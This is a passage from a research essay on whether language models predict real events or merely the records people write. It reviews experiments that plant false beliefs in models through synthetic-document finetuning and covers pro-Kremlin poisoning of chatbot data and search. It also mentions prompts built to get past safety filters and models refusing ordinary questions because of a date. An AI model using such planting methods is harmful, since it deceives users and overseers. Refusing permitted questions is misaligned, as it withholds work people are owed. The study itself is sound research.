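The same model can predict both events and records if it has learned who writes what and how reliably. Recognising a diary entry as Kujau's forgery helps the model predict how the entry continues, and also gives it a reason to ignore the entry as evidence about Hitler.

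The forged Hitler diaries are a poor test of whether a model predicts events or records. Historians exposed them long ago, so a record predictor asked about Hitler's movements would probably give the same answer as an event predictor, because the historians' answer is what usually follows such a question in text. The two predictors disagree only about forgeries that most of the training text still treats as genuine, and those are hard to find because nobody has exposed them. Researchers avoid this problem by planting false statements themselves.

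### Learning which source to trust

A language model can learn from next-token training alone to rely on one source more than another, as Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an openly released model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, after replacing most of their names with random aliases such as "xyz". Some training examples were definitions that linked an alias to a name, and others were questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living.

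Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. Definitions from the reliable source always fitted the answers, so if one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Those from the unreliable source never fitted. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases from both sources, this time without questions or answers.

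Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias. The training loss was practically the same for both sources' definitions. The model had therefore learned to predict both sources about equally well while making more use of what the reliable one had written, which is what a model would also need to do with the diaries.

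A source's good reputation also made the model easier to mislead. In another version, the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95% of the time. The model relied more on the reliable source's false definitions than on the unreliable source's true ones, even though answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

Trust in the reliable source doesn't easily explain one result. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model for the name behind an alias, it did better with definitions from a third source, which it had never seen before, than with those from the reliable source. They have no explanation for this, and it didn't happen when they trained the model on all the data in one stage.

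The researchers think the model probably learned more from reliable definitions in the first place, rather than storing each claim with its source and discounting doubtful claims when answering. A simple probe of the model's activity while it was answering could not detect which source had defined an alias, at least with the standard wording of the definitions. A training update on a reliable-looking definition was also closer in direction to an update on the correct answers than an update on an unreliable-looking definition was. If large models work this way, one that learned a forgery's contents when the source looked reliable might have trouble discarding them after someone exposes the forgery.

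"Reliable" in this experiment means that a source agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory could count as reliable in the same way. They used only artificial data, and the effect was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters and stronger in larger ones.

### Planting false facts

Synthetic document finetuning, which researchers at Anthropic described in early 2025, plants a more elaborate falsehood. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present a false claim as true, and researchers then train another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to plant 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The training data for each fact combined 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens with 40,000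 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. After training, the model used the higher figure in code for a smart oven. It also factored that figure into a bakery's maintenance budget, where temperature matters only because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Most of the planted beliefs survived when the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also survived four rounds of debate with another model. More time to reason didn't reliably help a different model, Qwen3-32B, recover the truth, and it changed its answer partway through at most about 10% of the time.

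Planting worked less reliably for obviously false claims. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Before training, the original model was tested on how much probability it gave each false claim when choosing between it and the truth. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well the planting worked on most tests.

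None of this shows that the model predicts records. If 40,000 varied documents agree on a claim and there is no evidence that they are fake, an event predictor should usually also predict that the claim is true, unless it was implausible to begin with. Tests that include evidence that the documents are unreliable are more informative.

In one such test, Slocum and colleagues varied the people and institutions named in the documents, citing famous and credible ones in some versions, invented ones in others and none in the rest. These changes did not affect whether the model treated the claims as true. An event predictor should give more weight to a claim from a reputable institution than to the same claim with no named source, although the difference might be small when so many documents agree. Krasheninnikov's model was trained on evidence of how often each source was right, whereas this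 model had to rely on whatever it had learned earlier about real institutions.

In a stricter test, the researchers put a warning at the top of every document. The warning called the text synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also listed which parts were false, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". When asked, the models easily recognised that these documents were untrustworthy, yet the warnings weakened only the obviously false beliefs. The table also shows whether a probe could tell planted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

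| Kind of false fact | Example | Did warnings weaken the belief? | Could a probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes | Yes |
| Subtly false | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Little or not at all | Yes |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Little or not at all | In 2 of 5 cases |
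| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Little or not at all | No |

A probe that detects a planted fact may be responding to some oddity of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words that express surprise, rather than to the model's disbelief.

The models carried the claim over from labelled text to unlabelled text, which neither predictor would have done. An event predictor would have ignored the labelled documents. A good record predictor would have learned to expect 450 °F in documents with the warning and 350 °F in documents without it, so it too would have given the usual temperature in an ordinary conversation. One likely reason for the models' behaviour is that every new document about the claim had the warning, so no example in this training penalised them for repeating the claim without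 it.

Slocum and colleagues found one way to limit a model's belief in false claims. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. They suggest that the model learned the falsehoods as part of a role. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document worked much less well, and fully prevented belief only in the obviously false claims.

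Planted facts can also affect beliefs that no document mentioned. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, an online report, used probes to test this in two smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept its unrelated beliefs but didn't always adjust the related ones. A good event predictor would adjust the related beliefs and leave the others unchanged.

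In a more recent experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) deliberately tied claims to a label that was not a warning. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, and placed a tag stating the relevant fact before each document. They tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training update. At the lowest rate, the model's belief in a false fact rose only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, the model came to believe the false fact even without the tag. Whether a claim stays tied to its label can therefore depend on the learning rate. A lower rate might also have made Slocum's warnings more effective, though nobody seems to have tested this.

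The training also changed how the model handled facts it had never seen, when Sutradhar and Roger put one in the tag. The share of answers that acted on the fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model scored low in large part because it often accepted the fact but attributed it to the prompt. After training, the model largely stopped distinguishing between what the prompt stated and what was true. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity, and found no more sign of them when the tagged fact was false than when it was true. The new beliefs were still weaker than those planted by training on a single fact, especially when a user argued against them.

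### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, people have tried to plant false claims on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

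In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported testing ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The AI Incident Database reproduces part of the report. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. NewsGuard's account of the network's tactic, which it called "grooming", covered both training data and the search engines that chatbots use. Some commentators nevertheless took the results to mean that the articles had entered the models' training data.

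Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its method of classifying answers, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. In their own test, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times each in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site.

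The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different chatbots and mostly different prompts. Alyukov and colleagues took five prompts from NewsGuard and wrote eight more, three about widely debunked claims and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. All 34 references to Pravda sites came in response to NewsGuard's prompts or the prompts about Pravda-only details.

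They attribute the references to "data voids", subjects that good sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web about such a subject may find little except propaganda. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda references should have appeared for every type of prompt.

This argument is weaker than it looks because we would expect false claims to appear mainly in response to obscure prompts whether the chatbot retrieved them or learned them in training. A model trained on Pravda articles would also be most likely to repeat them on subjects where its training data contained little else. The links are better evidence, since a chatbot that cites a current web page has probably just retrieved it.

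But retrieval may not explain all of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda references came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support the claim. The other 17 may have come from training data, other web pages or going along with the wording of the prompt. The best-supported conclusion is that retrieval produced the citations and that nobody has established an effect of training. It would help to repeat the prompts with web search turned off, using claims that first appeared before the training data ended.

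False claims can also enter training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors who used Pravda sites as sources, and Wikipedia is widely used as training text. A claim repeated there no longer carries the name of the site it came from, so a model that had learned to discount Pravda sites might still treat the claim as reliable.

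An event predictor that retrieves a Pravda article should treat it much like an entry from a doubtful diary. The chatbots often did something similar. Of the 30 answers that referred to a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. But developers train chatbots to be careful about contested news, so the warnings may reflect that training rather than an estimate of what happened.

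### Marking what people claim and what is true

Bengio's plan for rewriting training data, described in the first section, is meant to make a model distinguish claims from facts. It is part of Scientist AI, a design he and his colleagues proposed in 2025 and are developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. In an example from LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, the training data would contain "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666" instead of "Newton has an apple".

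The plan's main advantage is that nobody has to decide which documents are true. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that the form of a statement would depend on where the data came from. Even a claim in a scientific paper would count only as something that somebody wrote. A false claim then becomes a true statement about what its author wrote, and a model can learn from that record without having to predict that the claim is true.

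Marking could also keep a model's stated probabilities from merely repeating what writers say. A user could ask a model trained on marked data what share of bananas are green, putting the question in the form reserved for facts, which no careless writer ever used. The model would also learn to estimate whether a statement is true instead of which words come next, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes.

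For the meeting with the general, the training data would contain the diary's claim, the magazine's claim that Hitler wrote the diary, the forensic report and other historical documents. The model would have to find the most probable explanation of them all, and that explanation includes a forger, so its answer to "Hitler met the general that day" should be close to the 20% in the last row of the first table.

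The diaries also show how the marking could go wrong. Software that took the author's name from the title page would write "Hitler claimed", which is false, when it should write that a magazine published a document under Hitler's name. The form reserved for facts has a similar weakness, because Bengio and colleagues allow it for direct measurements. If the software turned the clogged rain gauge's log into "no rain fell", it would train the model on a falsehood marked as fact. Writing that the gauge recorded no rain would be safer.

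A harder problem is what "x is true" would come to mean to the model on subjects without measurements or proofs. The model never sees the right answer on these subjects, so it could learn to treat "x is true" as "careful writers agree on x". This would be a new form of the human simulator from the stolen diamond example. Bengio and colleagues accept that wording alone can't determine the meaning and say the broader pattern of evidence must do so. According to a summary of Bengio's talk, the approach doesn't fully solve the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and the model may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

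Propaganda can mislead a model even if its training data perfectly marks who claimed what. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the training data to mislead, which is hard to guarantee for text from the web. Suppose a website is twice as likely to publish a certain story if it is true than if it is false. Ten websites that independently publish it multiply the odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten copy the same source, together they multiply the odds only by 2. A model that treated the 150 Pravda sites as independent sources would be far too confident in their stories.

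Bengio and colleagues' 2026 argument is mathematical, and existing experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether the marking would work. Krasheninnikov's results are encouraging because random strings and ordinary training were enough for a model to learn to use two sources differently. But Slocum found, discouragingly, that models still absorbed claims that came with plain warnings. Neither study tested the plan, which would mark nearly all of a model's data and give the model separate practice at judging facts. Slocum's warnings appeared only on the new documents, after the model had already learned from a vast amount of unmarked text.

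A direct test could use claims that researchers know to be true or false, without giving the model that information. They would train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with each claim marked, then ask both about cases where most of the sources are wrong. A small version should be affordable. Training a full-sized model from scratch would be expensive, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio, and LawZero has raised about $35 million.

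## Prompts that contradict known facts

A prompt can also contain a false statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome." A language model's training data includes many texts that put the tower in Paris, which is strong evidence that the statement is false. What the model should output depends on what the prompt represents.

The prompt may mean that a document contains the sentence (R = s), that the tower is in Rome (W = Rome), or that someone put it there in an imagined world (do(W = Rome)). Here R is the text, s is the sentence and W is the tower's location. The "do" means that someone sets W from outside, which changes the effects of the tower's location but not its causes.

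The difference shows up in a question about the past, such as which city held the 1889 World's Fair, for which Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. Suppose the tower could be in Rome for only two reasons, whose probabilities here are invented. Either engineers moved it there too recently for the training data to mention it (9 in 10 billion), or the fair took place in Rome and every history is wrong (1 in 10 billion). If the tower is in Rome, one of these must be true, so the probability that Rome held the fair rises to 10%. If someone instead puts the tower in Rome, the histories are as reliable as before, and the probability stays at 1 in 10 billion.

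The sentence's existence supports different conclusions depending on who writes such sentences. The table gives invented figures for a world where the tower is in Paris.

| Source | Documents per billion that open with the sentence | Chance that the text continues as if the tower were in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 2 | 100% |
| Joke | 2 | 50% |
| Test of a language model | 5 | 60% |
| Honest mistake | 1 | 100% |

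That makes 10 documents per billion. Suppose that 1,000 per billion would open this way if the tower really were in Rome. The sentence would then be 100 times as common, so reading it raises the probability that the tower is in Rome from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million. An event predictor still puts the tower in Paris. A record predictor continues the novel, joke, test or mistake, and gives a 70% probability to text that treats the tower as being in Rome.

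| Condition | Probability that the tower is in Rome | Probability that the 1889 fair was in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence exists, R = s | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| The tower is in Rome, W = Rome | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Someone put it in Rome, do(W = Rome) | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |

People who ask "What if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome?" usually want the answer in the last row. Strictly, they want a counterfactual, which *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) computes by conditioning on what actually happened before making the change. In a good answer, the fair still takes place in Paris, but the tourists go to Rome. But a model receives even this question as text, so a record predictor answers with its estimate of what would follow such a question in a document.

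### Observation conditionals

A prompt conditions a model only on the existence of a record, which Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. Conditioning the model on a fact, such as the diamond being in the vault, requires observations that would be very unlikely if the fact were false.

What a model infers from an observation depends on the other information it has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine giving a model the observation that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, it may infer that he went home to his family. If its information includes the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, an earthquake becomes a better explanation.

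If an observation is unlikely enough, the best explanation may be that somebody wrote it as a prompt. Training data already contains many prompts and models' responses to them. A model that treats the observation as part of a prompt might predict how the user would continue the prompt, which is of little use to them.

Hubinger and colleagues consider hiding from the model that a text is a prompt, but they doubt this would work. Developers could train a second model to detect prompts, and users would keep only the prompts it classified as genuine documents. Developers could also attach dates and web addresses to training documents, and users could then attach them to prompts. But the second model would have to be as good at detecting prompts as the model being prompted, and some details are easy to check and practically impossible to fake. For example, a document from a world where somebody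 has factored a certain enormous number would contain the factors. The user can't supply them, and the model could detect false ones by multiplying them.

Hubinger and colleagues see more promise in a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the text were genuine. They think training could plausibly produce such a model but are quite uncertain. Even this model could go wrong, because the web contains collections of prompts, and an odd sentence may be more likely to appear there than anywhere else. Developers could remove these collections from the training data, or users could add details that rule them out. They expect developers to work on this problem anyway, since a model that only extends prompts is hard to sell.

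Inconsistent details can lead a model to treat a prompt as fiction. For example, it may treat a video that subtly violates the laws of physics as an animated film. Another AI system could generate more consistent observations, but the model might identify them as that system's work and start predicting its output. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the other system as a judge instead. The condition then becomes "the judge says this picture contains a dog", and nobody has to supply a picture.

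For fiction in general, they recommend adding observations. A textbook that might be an April Fools' joke becomes more credible if it is still online on other days, if reliable newspapers cover it and if experts endorse it with cryptographic signatures. They expect this to be enough in the long run. But the added observations must be hard to invent. In the tower example, they would have to multiply the odds that the sentence is true by 10 million to make it as likely to be true as false. A news report pasted into the prompt wouldn't do that, because a novelist or a tester could write one too.

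Later experiments partly support the idea of attaching web addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a model trained on documents with their addresses at the top. It scored 7.3% higher on a test of everyday knowledge when the prompt began with the address of factmonster.com, a children's reference site, than when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The model had evidently learned what to expect from each kind of source, but nobody tested whether an address stops it from treating an unlikely sentence as a prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also found, using artificial languages, that models trained with such labels became worse at inferring the source from the text alone. This problem is smaller when the prompt is long enough to make its source obvious, so a single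 false sentence without a label would be close to the worst case.

### A model's own output as evidence

A model can also mislead itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens, using a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

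Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as one more record of the expert, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now assigns a 100% probability to winning a prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2, but its actual chance is 50%.

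The mistake is in the factors 1 and 0, which describe someone who knows where the prize is. The model would have picked box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize was. If it treats its choice as an action, the calculation becomes

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The same reasoning showed that a forged diary entry is worthless as evidence, because the forger would have written it whatever happened. The model can still treat what it finds in the box as evidence, so it can learn from the effects of its actions but not from having chosen them.

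Language models face this problem constantly because each word they write becomes part of the text they condition on. If a model writes that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, and treats that sentence as if an informed author wrote it, it may build on the error. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a network to treat some data as observations and other data as actions, by using a different error signal for each. This requires someone to know which data are observations, which are actions, and what the causal relationships are.

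Hubinger and colleagues also note that if a model recognises a text as its own, almost any continuation is a correct prediction of what it will write next. They had GPT-3.5 write an article about AI and then complete the words "This article was written by", to which it added "an AI writer". When those words came before the article, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have recognised its own style, or it may have learned that only AI-written articles name their author so late. Its additional training as an assistant could also have made it more likely to mention AI.

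Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much a model's earlier mistakes affect its later work. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. Then they replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of correct and incorrect totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth step. The scoring allowed for a wrong starting total, so the drop in accuracy was not simply due to the planted errors carrying over.

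An event predictor would add the next number correctly whatever the log contained, while a record predictor would expect a log full of mistakes to contain more. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected. Perhaps these models imitate the log less because they work out each sum afresh.

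### Reasoning from a false premise

Researchers have tested for years whether models can reason from premises that contradict what they have learned. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks for GPT-4 and other models of the time. The models had to add in base 9, for instance, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also asked simple questions to check whether the models had understood the new rules. On most tasks, the models did better than chance but consistently worse than under the usual rules.

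In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking yes-or-no questions about causes. When the prompt stated something the models already knew, such as that excessive rain causes flooding, they were right 90 to 100% of the time. When it added something new, such as that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they were right 60 to 75% of the time. When it contradicted what they knew, their accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing.

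Some of those questions have debatable answers. In one, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether such rain helps cacti grow. The expected answer is yes, but the premise changes only one effect of heavy rain, which might still rot the cacti.

Better-controlled logic problems show a smaller gap. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on six sets of problems. Average accuracy was 72% when the content agreed with the models' knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, even though the instructions were to use only the premises given. The gap didn't grow as the arguments got longer, but it exceeded 30 points for some argument forms that involve negation.

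Open-ended questions remain difficult for newer models. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers, though its scores correlated well with people's.

Among answers that scored below 60 in this test, the share that drifted from the premise back to the actual world was 14.5% for GPT-5.5, 30.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38.8% for the two worst models. Missing or unsupported steps were more common for every model, appearing in 49.3% to 70.3% of these weak answers. Most of the failures therefore look like incomplete reasoning rather than a return to known facts.

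### What a failure shows

Suppose a prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then describes the tower's view of the Seine. The model may have failed to reason from the premise, or its developers may have trained it to correct users. It may also have inferred that the sentence came from a source where false statements are corrected, such as a quiz about common mistakes.

Weak reasoning is a plausible explanation. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) points out that models learn from what happened, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. But weak reasoning alone doesn't easily explain why the gap halved to 7 points when Joishy and colleagues had models judge whether the conclusion was believable before judging whether it followed. The researchers conclude that the models could do the logic but couldn't keep known facts from affecting their answers. The extra question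 may also have made it clearer that the false premises were deliberate, which would help a model that couldn't tell what kind of text the prompt was.

Comparing models before and after chat training shows how much that training contributes. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave three pairs of small models false statements such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". They presented each statement either as a single sentence or as a short passage with supporting details, such as Messi's career in the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the false statements.

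| Model | One sentence, before chat training | One sentence, after | Passage, before | Passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Chat training made the models resist a bare false sentence. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that added context lowered models' scores by 13.5 to 31.9% before such training and by 4.5 to 15.3% after it. But Pandere's models did not resist the passages, which suggests that chat training did not simply teach models to correct falsehoods. Inference about the source can explain the difference, since a bare falsehood looks like a test or a slip, while a detailed passage looks like an article. Repetition can also explain it, because the passages mention basketball more often.

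To rule out chat training as the cause, Yamin and colleagues built small models from scratch and taught them an artificial network of facts. These models also had trouble with false premises, even after training on examples. They had not been trained to correct users or trained on novels and jokes, so neither kind of training can explain the failures. This is good evidence that weak reasoning alone can cause such failures, at least in small models.

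A model's answer also depends on how the prompt introduces the falsehood. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Italian model on 25 facts. When a question presupposed a falsehood and asked about something else, the model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four. The model often still had the correct answer. Suppressing the internal signal for the false word restored that answer in 11 of 25 cases, while suppressing a random signal never did.

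This pattern fits record prediction, because people who reply to a question usually answer it without challenging its assumptions. A chat model that has learned to be agreeable could also produce it. Testing the same model before chat training would help separate the two explanations.

There is some direct evidence that models infer what kind of source they are reading. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained simple probes on a model's internal activity while it read a question. The probes could predict whether the answer would be truthful before the model wrote any of it. The model may have inferred from the question's style what sort of person would answer it, but questions with false assumptions are also harder to answer well, which could also explain the result.

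A model can also follow a prompt while containing information that contradicts it. Before Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B further, it attributed false facts to the prompt, and words such as "false" were more prominent in its internal activity when the supplied fact was false. The model was evidently treating the fact as something the prompt stated, which is what an observation conditional means.

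### Keeping the premise and changing the source

The best way to separate these explanations is to keep the false premise the same and change where it seems to come from. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They expressed each of 3,462 false statements in 19 ways and tested 18 models, some with chat training and some without. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both accepted the falsehood and rejected the truth.

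Appeals to authority, formal language and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive prompts, while statements such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least. Larger models and those with chat training tended to be harder to persuade. We would expect models to give more weight to authorities if they make inferences about the source. It is harder to explain why talking to the model as if it were a child also worked well, since that gives little evidence about whether the speaker is right.

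In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 chat models two conflicting tables, each attributed to a different source. The tables described invented people, places and products, so the models had no stored knowledge about them. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Slocum's models, by contrast, were not affected by the reputation of the sources in their training documents, so models may use a source's reputation more readily when that information is in the prompt. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, which should not happen with a good event predictor unless the repetitions are independent.

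Neither study compared a novel with a document written to correct errors, though a record predictor's output should differ most between those two. A test could put "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" on the first page of a novel, in a newspaper's corrections column and in a message from a user. The next sentence would always begin "From the top, visitors look out over the", and the model would complete it with the name of a river. The three versions should be equally long and mention Rome equally often. Researchers would run the test on the same model before and after chat training.

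A record predictor should favor the Tiber in the novel and the Seine in the corrections column, even before chat training. If the model chooses the Tiber in the novel but switches to the Seine for the user's message only after chat training, the likely cause of the switch is training to correct users. A model that reasons poorly might choose the Seine everywhere, but it should also fail on a version with an invented tower and invented cities where the prompt gives each city's river.

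An event predictor would also choose the Seine in every version if it took the sentence to be about the real tower. The researchers should therefore ask two more questions after each version: which river visitors would see if the sentence were true, and which river they actually see. A model that answers "the Tiber" to the first and "the Seine" to the second can reason from the premise without treating it as fact, whatever it wrote as the next line of the novel.

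## Prompts dated after the training data ends

Every model has a cutoff date, after which its training data contains nothing. No current model has trained on a document written in 2035, but the heading "12 March 2035" doesn't contradict anything in the training data, unlike the sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome."

Given an article dated 2035, an event predictor forecasts the world of 2035, while a record predictor estimates who would have written such an article. If the record predictor's training data ends in 2025, every document in that data dated 2035 was written in 2025 or earlier, for example by a novelist, someone making a joke or someone who mistyped the year. The record predictor therefore continues the article as one of them would.

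### Does the recording process have an end date?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on what the model has learned about the recording process. If it has learned that collection stopped before 2035, no document dated 2035 can be genuine. But they point out that a model must be somewhat uncertain about when collection stopped. Training data contains documents from many dates, so later ones would not be unusual, and developers may fine-tune a model on newer text than it was first trained on.

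Even slight uncertainty about when collection ended can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every billion documents collected up to 2025 are dated 2035: 12 stories, 5 jokes and 3 documents with mistyped dates. If collection had continued until 2036, another 30 million per billion would be genuine documents from 2035.

| Model's probability that collection continued until 2036 | Probability that the article is really from 2035 |
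|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 60% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15% |
| 0 | 0% |

The last row has the lowest log loss, because all 20 such documents in the training data are false. A model in the first row has a loss about 10.6 bits higher on each of them. But they are so rare that the difference averages 0.0000002 bits per document across the training data, hundreds of times less than the loss from the rarest instrument fault in the first section. Training may therefore have little effect on which row a model ends up in.

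Hubinger and colleagues guessed in early 2023 that models of the time mostly wrote about an altered present when prompted for text from the future. They didn't think this was necessarily bad, since real forecasts of later decades might include text written by dangerous AI systems. But a model confined to the present can only produce what somebody might plausibly write now. If the prompt calls for something almost nobody could, the model may infer a bizarre explanation for it.

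### Early authenticity tests

Their evidence came from GPT-3.5, which tended to use "today" for the actual present when told to write a text from the future. They also asked one version, text-davinci-002, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same article with an earlier date and the text contained no obvious clue to the year.

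A record predictor with an end date should reject articles dated after it, but the model did so inconsistently. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of the Democrats' success in midterm elections in years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. A model that makes these errors is probably not inferring when a document could have been written.

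Hubinger and colleagues once included an example in which they added a future date to the title of a paper claiming to solve AI alignment. They withdrew the example after more tests convinced them that the date's effect wasn't clearly real. They say they believe only weakly that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six models on questions whose answers don't depend on the date, changing only the date in the system prompt, the hidden text at the top of a conversation. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 turned a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%. GPT-3.5's verdict on an article might have changed between the prompts dated 2050 and 2100 simply because any change of date can alter some answers. A convincing authenticity test would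 need many articles and many dates, to show that rejections rise after the cutoff by more than this background rate.

Zahran and colleagues also searched for the dates that changed each model's output most. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general-knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute the large losses in the two Llama models mostly to refusals triggered by the date. Neither an event predictor nor a record predictor has an obvious reason to refuse a general-knowledge question because of the date, so the refusals probably come from chat training. Some of the dates that lowered scores were in the past, such as 1941 and 1963. The four non-Llama models had no statistically significant losses.

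### Real papers from after the cutoff

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether twelve language models could identify fabricated bibliography entries. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real entries in the main set, which mostly covers 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of real entries from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer real entries.

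This looks like a record predictor rejecting documents from beyond its end date, but there is a simpler explanation. Suppose a model recognises 60% of real papers from before its cutoff and no fabricated ones, and half of all entries are real. An older paper that it doesn't recognise is then real with probability

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

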